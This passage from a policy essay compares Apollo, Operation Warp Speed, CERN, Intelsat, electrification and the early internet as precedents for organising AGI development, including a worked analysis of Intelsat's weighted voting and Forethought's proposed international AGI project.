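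Much of what Chessen and Martell propose is adoption of this kind, so Apollo offers little evidence that it would work. Attempts to apply Apollo's management methods to more ordinary problems, such as running cities, were less successful, according to the Kirkus review of historian Roger Launius's book on the programme's legacy. Chessen and Martell point to Apollo's wider benefits, including new technology, school outreach and scholarships, one of which paid for Martell's mother's mathematics degree. But these were by-products of the effort to reach the Moon, so they don't show that a programme aimed directly at broad benefits would produce more of them. The agricultural extension offices are a better precedent for the adoption work, because their purpose was to spread new methods.

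Extension offices also need steady funding for decades, and Apollo did not have that. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 percent in 1966, three years before the first landing, and fell to about 1 percent by 1975. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and the final crew left the Moon in December 1972. NASA's *Managing America to the Moon* describes Apollo as the work of people and organisations that came together for a relatively brief period. D'Souza and colleagues say other missions are short-lived too, because people accept unusual authority and disruption only while they believe there is an emergency.

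Losing funding mattered less for Apollo, which had already paid for most of its equipment by the time of the landing. The same loss could ruin an AI programme whose main purpose was adoption. If Congress considered the job done once AGI arrived, it might cut the funding just as schools, hospitals and small businesses began to need help using AGI.

### How Warp Speed worked

Operation Warp Speed is closer to the situation in AI than Apollo is, because it worked with companies that were already developing a product, while Apollo's contractors built machines that had almost no other customer. The government launched Warp Speed in May 2020 to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021, although new vaccines usually take about ten years.

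The designers of Operation Warp Speed modelled it on the Manhattan Project and almost named it "Manhattan Project II", according to the Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023). Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, ran the science, and General Gustave Perna ran the logistics. Both men could make most decisions without asking permission. Unlike General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, they worked towards a publicly announced goal.

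The programme backed six vaccines, two from each of three types of technology. It chose different types because vaccines of the same type can fail for the same reason. D’Souza and colleagues illustrate this with estimates for 20 vaccines then in development. The four most promising each had a 28.8 percent chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would work was:

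1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74.3 percent

But three of the four used inactivated virus, so if one failed, the others probably would too, and the real figure was 63.1 percent. Replacing one of those three with a vaccine based on messenger RNA (mRNA) raised it to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6 percent chance of success on its own. The two mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer and Moderna, became the main ones used in the United States.

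The government also agreed to buy doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the contracts in *COVID-19* (2021). Pfizer would receive $19.50 a dose, but only after regulators had authorised its vaccine and the company had delivered the doses. Moderna needed money sooner, so the government paid for trials and then made further payments as the company reached production milestones. It also promised Moderna an extra $3 a dose if regulators authorised its vaccine by 31 January 2021. The first awards to the six companies were worth about $12.8 billion. The government did not generally obtain the vaccine formulas, so the companies could keep their trade secrets even though the programme had a public goal.

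Companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were under way, and the government accepted that it might pay for doses it could never use. The companies also overlapped some stages of testing, but they collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, but production was slower. By the end of January the two companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32 percent of what they owed by the end of March.

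All of this depended on knowing what counted as a working vaccine. On 30 June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that a vaccine would have to be at least 50 percent effective compared with a placebo (Fox 2020, *Coronavirus vaccines need to have 50% efficacy or better, FDA says*). The FDA also required the lower end of the statistical margin of error to be above 30 percent, so that a company could not pass with a lucky result from a small trial. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines both scored about 95 percent.

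### A Warp Speed for AI

In the Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed copying the US Covid-19 vaccine programme. He thinks a new Manhattan Project is not feasible because the best researchers work for a few private companies. Under his plan, the government would define the goal and set the tests for it, help coordinate computing power, and protect the companies from spies. It would also fund a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and start-ups, form partnerships with allies, and manage what the public learns about the results.

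The programme's goal would be "AIR-10", an AI system that could make ten years of progress in AI research in one year. Laye was certain that, with the right coordination, the programme would reach this goal within a year. The government did not adopt the plan, so his prediction was not tested.

Laye is right to start with a definition and a test, but his goal of a tenfold speed-up in AI research is much harder to measure than a vaccine's effect. A vaccine trial compares vaccinated people with people given a placebo. To measure the speed-up, someone would have to know how fast the field would have moved without the AI system. Researchers can time individual tasks with and without AI, but faster coding may not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. Companies could also train their models to do well on the government's chosen test, while vaccine makers cannot prepare trial volunteers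 to respond better to a vaccine.

The Institute for Progress warns that Warp Speed is an unhelpful comparison when the product is poorly specified, requires a major scientific advance or could take many forms. AGI has at least the first and last of these problems. Narrower AI products may have none of them.

Warp Speed also addressed a market failure. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that early vaccine manufacturing capacity was worth $5,800 to society for each course of vaccine, while the United States paid at most $40. Companies could not collect most of that value from customers, so they had too little reason to hurry. D'Souza and colleagues consider an Alzheimer's treatment a poorer candidate for the model because its developer can already expect large profits. They see a stronger case for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which has few paying customers and a clear target of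 $100 a ton.

Frontier AI is more like the Alzheimer's treatment. The leading companies already have customers and investors, so a government promise to buy AGI might mostly pay for work they would do anyway. According to Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, companies in the Genesis Mission contribute first in the hope of earning revenue later, which is the reverse of the vaccine arrangement. Advance purchase would make more sense for products that protect the public but bring companies little profit, provided officials can test them. An example is data-centre equipment that can withstand a specified kind of attack.

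## The case for a shared international project like CERN or Intelsat

Apollo and Operation Warp Speed served US goals, and other governments had little say in them. Some writers want several governments to develop advanced AI together, so that no single state or company controls it. They usually cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model, and less often Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Unlike CERN, which gives its results away, Intelsat sold a service and paid its investors a return.

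### How CERN works

Twelve states founded CERN under a convention that took effect in 1954. European physicists were leaving for the United States, and few countries could afford an accelerator that could compete with the American ones. Each member has one vote on the council, whatever it pays. Contributions are based on national income, and the original convention capped any one state's share at a quarter of the total. The convention also ruled out work for military requirements and required CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

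Visiting scientists, most of them employed by universities in their own countries, design and run CERN's experiments. This arrangement has supported very long projects. The council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, the machine started up in 2008, and physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. By comparison, NASA began cancelling Apollo landings about nine years after Kennedy's speech.

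### What a "CERN for AI" would copy

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" borrow different parts of this design. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory where leading researchers would have excellent equipment, choose their own research and build AI that people can trust. It presents the laboratory as a remedy for Europe's scattered investment and weak venture capital. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggested a joint project for safety research only, which would give scientists computing power and access to advanced models. The same year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would have shared membership like CERN but work under tight security rather than openly. It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

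CERN can be open because particle physics has little commercial or military value. No country can make a weapon from its findings on the Higgs boson, and CERN has no customers to lose by publishing them. If a shared AI laboratory published its best model, any company could sell it and any army could use it. If it kept the model secret, it would lose the openness that makes CERN easy for its members to agree on. A ban on military work would not solve this, because a model that can find security flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's.

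CERN also had no private competitors. Physicists who wanted to use a large collider had to join a public project, while AI researchers can join a company that has more computing power than any public laboratory and pays better.

Even the World Wide Web, CERN's most valuable commercial by-product, is an awkward precedent for Europe. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN, which made it free for anyone to use in 1993, and American companies made the largest fortunes from it. This was good for the world, but the Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to stimulate European innovation, and a duty to publish would help foreign competitors just as much.

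The comparison works better for research that countries want their rivals to have, such as ways to keep AI systems under control, and for scientific uses of AI whose results are public anyway. A laboratory limited to this work could copy most of CERN's rules. But many supporters of an international project want it to control the most capable models, which this laboratory would not do.

### The European plans

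Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI. In February 2025 she announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, and described it as a public-private partnership on CERN's scale, according to The Good Lobby, a campaign group. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. Bidding for at least seven of them ran from 30 July to 12 November 2026. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion and the expected private investment at another €20 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of this was committed when bidding opened, and that the chips would still be American.

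The European Commission's Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is closer to CERN in purpose. The Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* describes it as a "virtual European institute" that will pool computing power, data, researchers and funding. RAISE will spend €600 million from the EU's research budget on access to the gigafactories, but it will not create a new physical institute, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. In October 2026, companies including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind pledged support, which can be models, computing capacity or training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

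On 2 December 2026 seven countries went further and launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). They are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the Commission. The plan combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

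This is roughly what CERN spends in a year, and far less than each of the largest American technology companies spends annually on data centres. EFAI also has a different purpose from CERN's. Its founders want "sovereign" AI that reduces Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, so they have a reason to keep valuable results to themselves.

CERN's founders were trying to catch up with the United States, which has never been a full member, and the European AI plans have the same starting point. These cases suggest that countries that are behind will pool their money, but they are little evidence of whether a country that is ahead would share control. Intelsat is the better precedent for that question.

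### Why the United States shared its satellites

The fullest account of the comparison is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could manage the arrival of very advanced AI. The study claims that Intelsat shows how an international AGI project might work, but not that such a project is desirable.

Intelsat and Apollo both began with a 1961 speech by President Kennedy, who also committed the United States to a global system of communications satellites. The Soviet Union was ahead in human spaceflight, but the United States led in communications satellites and could expect a quick success. American officials also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and to carry American broadcasts there.

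Without government action, the satellite system would probably have belonged to AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T was working on satellites in medium-altitude orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Most of its traffic ran between America and Europe, so it had little reason to serve poorer countries. The government preferred satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. The Pentagon liked them too, because troops could carry the ground equipment.

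Officials disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department favoured private ownership because it expected legislation to take too long, while the State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership. Congress compromised in the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962, which provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). The company was established on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Telecommunications companies held half of its shares and the public held the rest. Each group chose six of the fifteen directors, and the president appointed the other three.

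European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that their technology was not good enough, so they negotiated as a bloc. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight, and kept the talks away from the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the act. To get favourable terms quickly, the Americans promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later.

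The members paid for the satellites in proportion to their shares, and COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. The treaty, printed in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), carefully limited what the members shared. When bids were equally good, COMSAT was to spread contracts among members roughly according to their shares. Members could use inventions from the jointly funded work without paying royalties, but only for the shared system. This rule excluded rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads, so the United States shared its satellite technology without having to share the most dangerous technology involved.

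### The voting rule in numbers

Each Intelsat member's votes equalled its percentage share, which negotiators based on estimated telephone traffic. At the start, the United States, represented by COMSAT, had 61.0 of the 100 votes. The European members together had 30.5, including 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and Germany. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0.

The committee that governed Intelsat tried to act unanimously. If it failed, a simple majority settled ordinary questions, so the United States could win alone. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 more:

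61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5

For some of these matters the requirement fell after 60 days without a decision:

61.0 + 8.5 = 69.5

The lower figure applied to choosing the satellites for the first global system and to the budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the first satellites working.

| Members in favour | Votes | Enough at first (73.5)? | Enough after 60 days, where allowed (69.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
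| United States alone | 61.0 | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, France and Germany | 73.2 | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

If Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the Americans, a united Europe could therefore delay the first global system by 60 days but not stop it. If one of the three joined the Europeans, the proposal failed. Europe could not stall by staying away from meetings either, because a quorum also required the largest member's votes plus 8.5. On the other listed matters, such as what to charge for using the satellites, the higher requirement stayed in place, so a united Europe could block a decision permanently. The United States alone could block a decision on any of the fourteen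 listed matters.

New members changed these numbers. Everyone's share shrank to make room for them, but together they could take no more than 17 percent, so each founder kept at least 83 percent of its original share. Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1 percent and the lowest possible share as 50.5 percent, but these two figures do not fit together:

60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9

61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6

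The treaty's figure of 61.0 produces a minimum share just above half, so the study's 60.1 looks like an error. The difference matters because 60.1 would lower that minimum to 49.9 percent, and the United States could then have lost a vote on an ordinary question.

Dilution also weakened Europe, because the rule that gave the allies real influence in 1964 would have given Europe much less of it once many smaller countries had joined. With newcomers at their maximum of 17 percent, the European founders would have held about 25.3 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan about 7.1 percent. The United States could then have found its extra 12.5 votes among the newcomers alone, without any European votes.

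In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously. The voting rule may still have mattered, since members who know they would lose a vote often settle beforehand.

### From global coverage to privatization

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. By 1969 its satellites covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Forethought considers this fast because it came only eight years after Kennedy's speech. The coverage was still about two years later than the treaty's target of late 1967.

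Intelsat faced little competition, partly because the United States controlled the only rockets available to its allies. From 1965 American policy prohibited launching communications satellites outside Intelsat. The Soviet Union's alternative, Intersputnik, began in 1971 and stayed small.

The promised renegotiation opened in 1969. The 1964 treaty had aimed for a permanent agreement by the start of 1970, but the new terms took effect only in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, regardless of how much the United States used the system. They also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979 and gave members a procedure for setting up regional satellite systems. A new assembly gave each country one vote, although weighted voting continued in the bodies that ran the business.

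The Americans had expected to lose influence and accepted this because they cared most about the early choices, especially the choice of orbit. Intelsat later lost customers to domestic and regional satellites and, in the 1990s, to fibre-optic cables. The end of the Cold War greatly reduced American interest in winning over developing countries, and in 2001 the members privatized the organisation. By then, most of the reasons for creating Intelsat no longer applied, so its privatization is weak evidence against the model.

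### Where AGI differs from satellites

Forethought lists four differences between satellites and AGI, and argues that some of them make the model more suitable:

- **Size of the benefits.** The study compares a satellite communications market of about $23 billion with an AI market of more than $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. If a small share would make a country rich, its government may accept unequal terms.
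- **Military importance.** Armies used communications satellites, but AGI could help with intelligence, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. The United States would be less willing to share it, and laws on military exports could prevent sharing even if governments agreed.
- **Government involvement.** Governments paid for much of the early satellite research, and the American government controlled the rockets. Private companies lead AI development and own nearly all the chips.
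- **Dependence on allies.** The United States could build satellites alone. For AI it relies on chips from TSMC in Taiwan and on chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

Military importance is the hardest of these to overcome. Intelsat's agreement could exclude rockets, and armed forces set up separate satellite systems for secret communications. With AGI, the same model may be both the valuable commercial product and the dangerous military one. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few trusted allies, perhaps only the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. That would make sharing easier, but it would also make the project less international and give countries outside it more to fear.

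Large benefits can also make an agreement harder to reach. According to the study, a country may accept a small share of an enormous gain. But the larger the gain, the more the leading country has to lose by offering a share. In 1964 the United States gave up part of a business it expected to be lucrative, but that business would never have made it dominant over its allies.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

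Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sets out a specific plan. Forethought presents it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the Five Eyes plus four countries that matter to chip production: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. China could join later but would not be a founder, because the US would presumably refuse. Taiwan would not be a founder either, even though TSMC is based there, because including Taiwan might keep China away.

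The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Forethought wants this monopoly, at least for a short time, so the developers could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train such models would receive part of the profits, cheap access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

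The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. The plan reserves 10 percent for countries that follow the rules and offers the remaining 23 percent to later investors, including companies. As in Intelsat, votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies could not vote. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a shareholding model that relies much more on private investors.

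Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes. In the main text they would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four of the other founders could block one. The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves this second requirement out. That could matter a great deal. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would be:

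52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 percent

The United States could then make even major decisions alone. The requirement for six founders would prevent this, so a real treaty would need to include it.

Forethought's proposal would use physical safeguards as well as votes to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Intelsat neither had nor needed such safeguards, because seizing the satellites would have been pointless for the United States without foreign ground stations. An AGI system would not depend on other countries in this way once it was running, so the physical safeguards would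 have to work the first time.

The plan also copies Intelsat's interim agreement. Members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The allies in Intelsat gained bargaining power while they waited because they were learning to build satellites themselves. With AGI, the leader's advantage might grow instead, and a promise to renegotiate would then be worth much less.

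### What a leading state would need

Intelsat suggests that a leading state will share control only if its partners have something it needs. The United States wanted ground stations in many countries, and it needed an international body, in which each country had one vote, to reserve radio frequencies. In AI, allies could offer money, researchers and chip-making equipment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, which would make partners' money attractive. It also imagines allies threatening to withhold equipment or to build a joint competitor, an "Airbus for AGI". Threatening to withhold equipment would work best before the United States had enough chips to build AGI, so allies who waited for proof that AGI was close might act too late.

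The leader must also prefer sharing to what would happen otherwise. Kennedy's officials disliked the idea of an AT&T monopoly enough to create a new company and invite foreign governments to invest. The present US administration treats the leading AI companies as partners in a race for global dominance, and has shown no similar wish to replace them with an international body. Forethought thinks this could change if American leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But it thinks they are more likely to see AI as important in the way electricity or the internet was.

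A shared project is also easier to agree to when the leading country has a comfortable lead. In the early 1960s American officials knew that the Soviet Union was behind in communications satellites, so two years of negotiation did not seem dangerous. Chinese AI developers are only months behind the best American models, so an American president might refuse any arrangement that slowed decisions. But a project that combined the resources of nine countries could have a larger lead than the United States would have alone. Which effect is stronger depends on how well the partners could work together, and Forethought lists bureaucracy and poor decisions among its main worries.

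Finally, the leader has to keep enough control to protect its main interests while giving its partners a reason to trust it. The United States did this in Intelsat with a guaranteed majority on ordinary matters, a list of questions that needed allied votes, and a promise to renegotiate, which it kept. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan suggests that rivals are harder to satisfy than allies, and Intelsat succeeded without the Soviet Union. An AGI project that left out China would need some other way to stop China from building AGI first. Forethought mainly proposes offering benefits to countries that hold back and cutting off AI trade with those that do not.

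## The case that AI is an open, iterative and commercial technology

The proposals modelled on the Manhattan Project, Apollo, CERN and Intelsat differ mostly over who should run a project to build AGI. Other writers doubt that there should be a single project. They compare AI to electricity or the internet, which companies, universities and governments developed over decades without a common plan. They want governments to regulate how people use AI and to help it spread, while leaving development mostly to companies.

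### How iterative research differs from a crash programme

A crash programme begins with a narrow objective set by its leaders. In iterative research, developers build something that works moderately well, watch how people use it and then decide what to build next. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" in November 2022 and learned how much demand there was only after the release.

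The leaders of a crash programme choose its technical approaches, as Groves and Oppenheimer did for the bomb. In open research, nobody can make that choice for the whole field. If one laboratory rejects a researcher's idea, the researcher can take it to another laboratory or to an investor. The field wastes effort on duplicated work and dead ends, but no single bad decision can rule out a good approach.

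The staff of a crash programme have to find most errors themselves, and because their work is compartmentalized, few of them know enough to notice one. Developers who release products iteratively learn about faults from their users, and if they also publish their methods, rivals and academics can check the work. This is a good way to find faults that show up quickly and do little harm, but a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

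A crash programme delivers its result to the government that paid for it, and ends when it meets its objective or loses its funding. The results of open research spread through publications, sales, licences and employees who change jobs, and the research continues as long as people keep finding uses for it. If AI develops like electricity rather than the atomic bomb, there is no reason to expect it to be finished by a particular date.

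### Electrification

Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical light bulb in 1879 and opened a power station on Pearl Street in New York in 1882. His direct current could reach customers only within about a mile. George Westinghouse's company promoted alternating current, which travelled much further, and the two systems competed for business for years. No authority chose between them, and alternating current won because it was cheaper over long distances. In 1896 it carried power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo.

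At the turn of the twentieth century, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes these figures from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. Factories took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to become half electrified, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work.

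The layout of existing factories was one reason for the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that often required a new building, and owners did not want to scrap a factory that still ran. After the First World War, mains power became cheaper and more reliable, and new limits on immigration made workers more expensive, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Manufacturing productivity then grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s, according to the History News Network.

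Factory owners faced obstacles to electrification besides their own habits. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. More productive factories may have electrified first, which would make electricity look more useful than it was, so for textiles the study follows the same factories over time. It finds large gains from electrification and attributes many owners' failure to adopt it partly to a lack of finance and infrastructure.

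Homes also gained electricity gradually. The share of homes with it rose from 8 percent in 1907 to 34.7 percent in 1920 and 80 percent in 1941, according to *The System Builders*, a set of lecture slides on the history of technology.

Private companies built most of the early American electric systems, and regulation came later. New York and Wisconsin put electric companies under state commissions in 1907, and other states followed. Companies still saw little profit in running lines to farms, so in the mid-1930s the federal government began lending money for rural lines. Britain went further, creating a central board in 1926 to build a national grid because its many local systems were incompatible, and nationalising the industry after the Second World War. People who cite electricity to argue against central control are therefore mostly describing its first few decades.

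### The early internet

The internet began as ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon's research agency opened in 1969 to link computers at universities and research centres. Its designers published their technical proposals as "Requests for Comments", which other engineers could criticise and implement. Later, anyone who followed the shared rules for sending data could connect a new network or write a new application without asking for approval. Email was not among ARPANET's original purposes, but it soon became the main use.

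The book *Plurality* describes how the United States pioneered ARPANET, then left almost all further development of personal computing and networks to private companies. By the time the government closed its main internet backbone in 1995 and companies took over the traffic, public money had supported the research for a quarter of a century. The internet is therefore good evidence for openness and iteration, but weaker evidence that companies can develop such a technology without the state.

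People also had to learn how to handle misuse of the internet. Self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers took down leading shopping sites and search engines. The main response was to make systems harder to attack. Companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested them automatically, released fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws.

The US government also tried to restrict encryption software. It controlled exports, proposed that the software include a way for the authorities to decrypt data, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tell this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require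 Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They admit that the transition was painful and that more government help with security might have reduced the harm. The case shows that a government can restrict a useful technology too much, but it is a weaker guide to AI policy if AI could help someone cause a pandemic, which encryption software could not.

### AI as normal technology

Martin and Halina thought AI lacked the special conditions of the bomb project and suggested the electrical grid as a better comparison. The grid grew piecemeal while people argued about its form and who should control it. Engineers gradually joined it to existing systems, and its effects were large but spread thinly across society. It started in the private sector and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Martin and Halina also thought that comparisons with nuclear weapons encourage people to imagine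 utopia or disaster and neglect the smaller changes that AI could make to existing systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean minor.

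Their forecast rests on a sequence of stages:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn it into products.
3. People and organisations decide to use the products and learn how.
4. Organisations, professions and laws change to take advantage of them.

Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a better model does not necessarily speed up the later ones. A hospital may still need approval from a regulator and new rules about who is responsible for a mistake. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how people judge their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly.

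The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can give a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the economic effect depends on how many of them use it, how often and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis only rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

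The first of these examples also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Doctors' habits are better evidence for slow diffusion, because a software update cannot change who is liable for a wrong diagnosis.

### Ding on national power

Jeffrey Ding, whose work Chessen and Martell draw on, applies the same distinction to competition between countries. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (summarised in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026), Ding argues that in past technological revolutions, the balance of power shifted towards the country that built the institutions to spread a new technology across its economy, which was not always the country that pioneered it. In the late nineteenth century,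 Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding credits this largely to American success in spreading machine-based manufacturing, helped by wide training in mechanical engineering.

For AI, Ding's argument supports training engineers and helping ordinary firms rather than racing to build the first AGI. It is strongest for economic power, which takes a long time to build. Military power can change faster, as it did in 1945, when the atomic bomb transformed it without spreading through the economy. Ding's few historical cases also cannot show what would happen if the first country to build AGI could use it to stop its rivals from catching up.

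### Standards, liability and resilience

If the effects of AI depend on its uses, then the authorities that already oversee those uses should do most of the regulating. For example, medical regulators can judge diagnostic tools, and financial regulators can judge automated lending systems. Technical standards can also help. American insurers began funding safety tests of electrical equipment in the 1890s because they were paying for electrical fires. Liability gives users a reason to be careful, as malpractice law already does for doctors. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with laws against existing harms such as deepfakes.

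To prepare for disasters, they recommend making society more resilient, so that it can better withstand and recover from harm from any source. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get help finding their security flaws. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders better, since someone planning a biological attack needs materials and equipment as well as instructions.

The main alternative, nonproliferation, tries to prevent most people from getting dangerous capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it was enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. RAND also found that the difference between physical and nonphysical assets mattered in governing earlier technologies. An AI model is a file, and open-weight developers match the best closed models within months. To keep a capability scarce, governments would have to license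 models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps limit paid access. Kapoor and Narayanan call such measures extraordinary when they address harm that has not yet happened, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass the normal democratic process.

One argument for wide access to AI comes from computer security. Programs that search for software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years. They have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders could examine their own systems more closely than attackers could.

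In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal in this sense. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson accepts their view of jobs and growth but doubts that it covers the dangers, because AI develops risky abilities that even its makers do not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan concede an important part of this, that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Their case on safety therefore depends on whether defenders can prepare in time.

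If companies gave each new model to hospitals and software makers a few months before releasing it to everyone, defenders could repair many flaws before attackers had the same tool. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders this time, but they object to relying on the delay and neglecting the repairs. They think the US government is likely to do this because restricting a few companies takes less coordination than improving security in thousands of schools and hospitals.

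### Bostrom's worldwide shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom also favours leaving development to companies, but for different reasons. He takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously and wants an arrangement that could be in place before one begins. Under his proposal, one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. In June 2025 Bostrom thought the existing industry was already fairly close to this model.

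His detailed example is a single American company. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, up to perhaps 20 percent per country. The US government could block unsafe products and demand protection against spies, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise credible, the company could place some data centres abroad. Several countries could also hold digital keys that would let them shut down the American data centres if enough of them agreed that the US government had broken its promise.

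Bostrom's main reason for using companies is that property law already exists and powerful people have an interest in defending it. Wealthy Americans with shares would oppose a government seizure, and a foreign state with shares would have somewhat less reason to race or to sabotage the company. He compares the plan with each of the better-known models:

- **Manhattan Project:** a national project would need huge public funds and would put AGI under a security agency. It would also exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States.
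- **CERN:** an international laboratory would need public money too, and would take a long time to set up. Staff from many countries would make secrets hard to protect.
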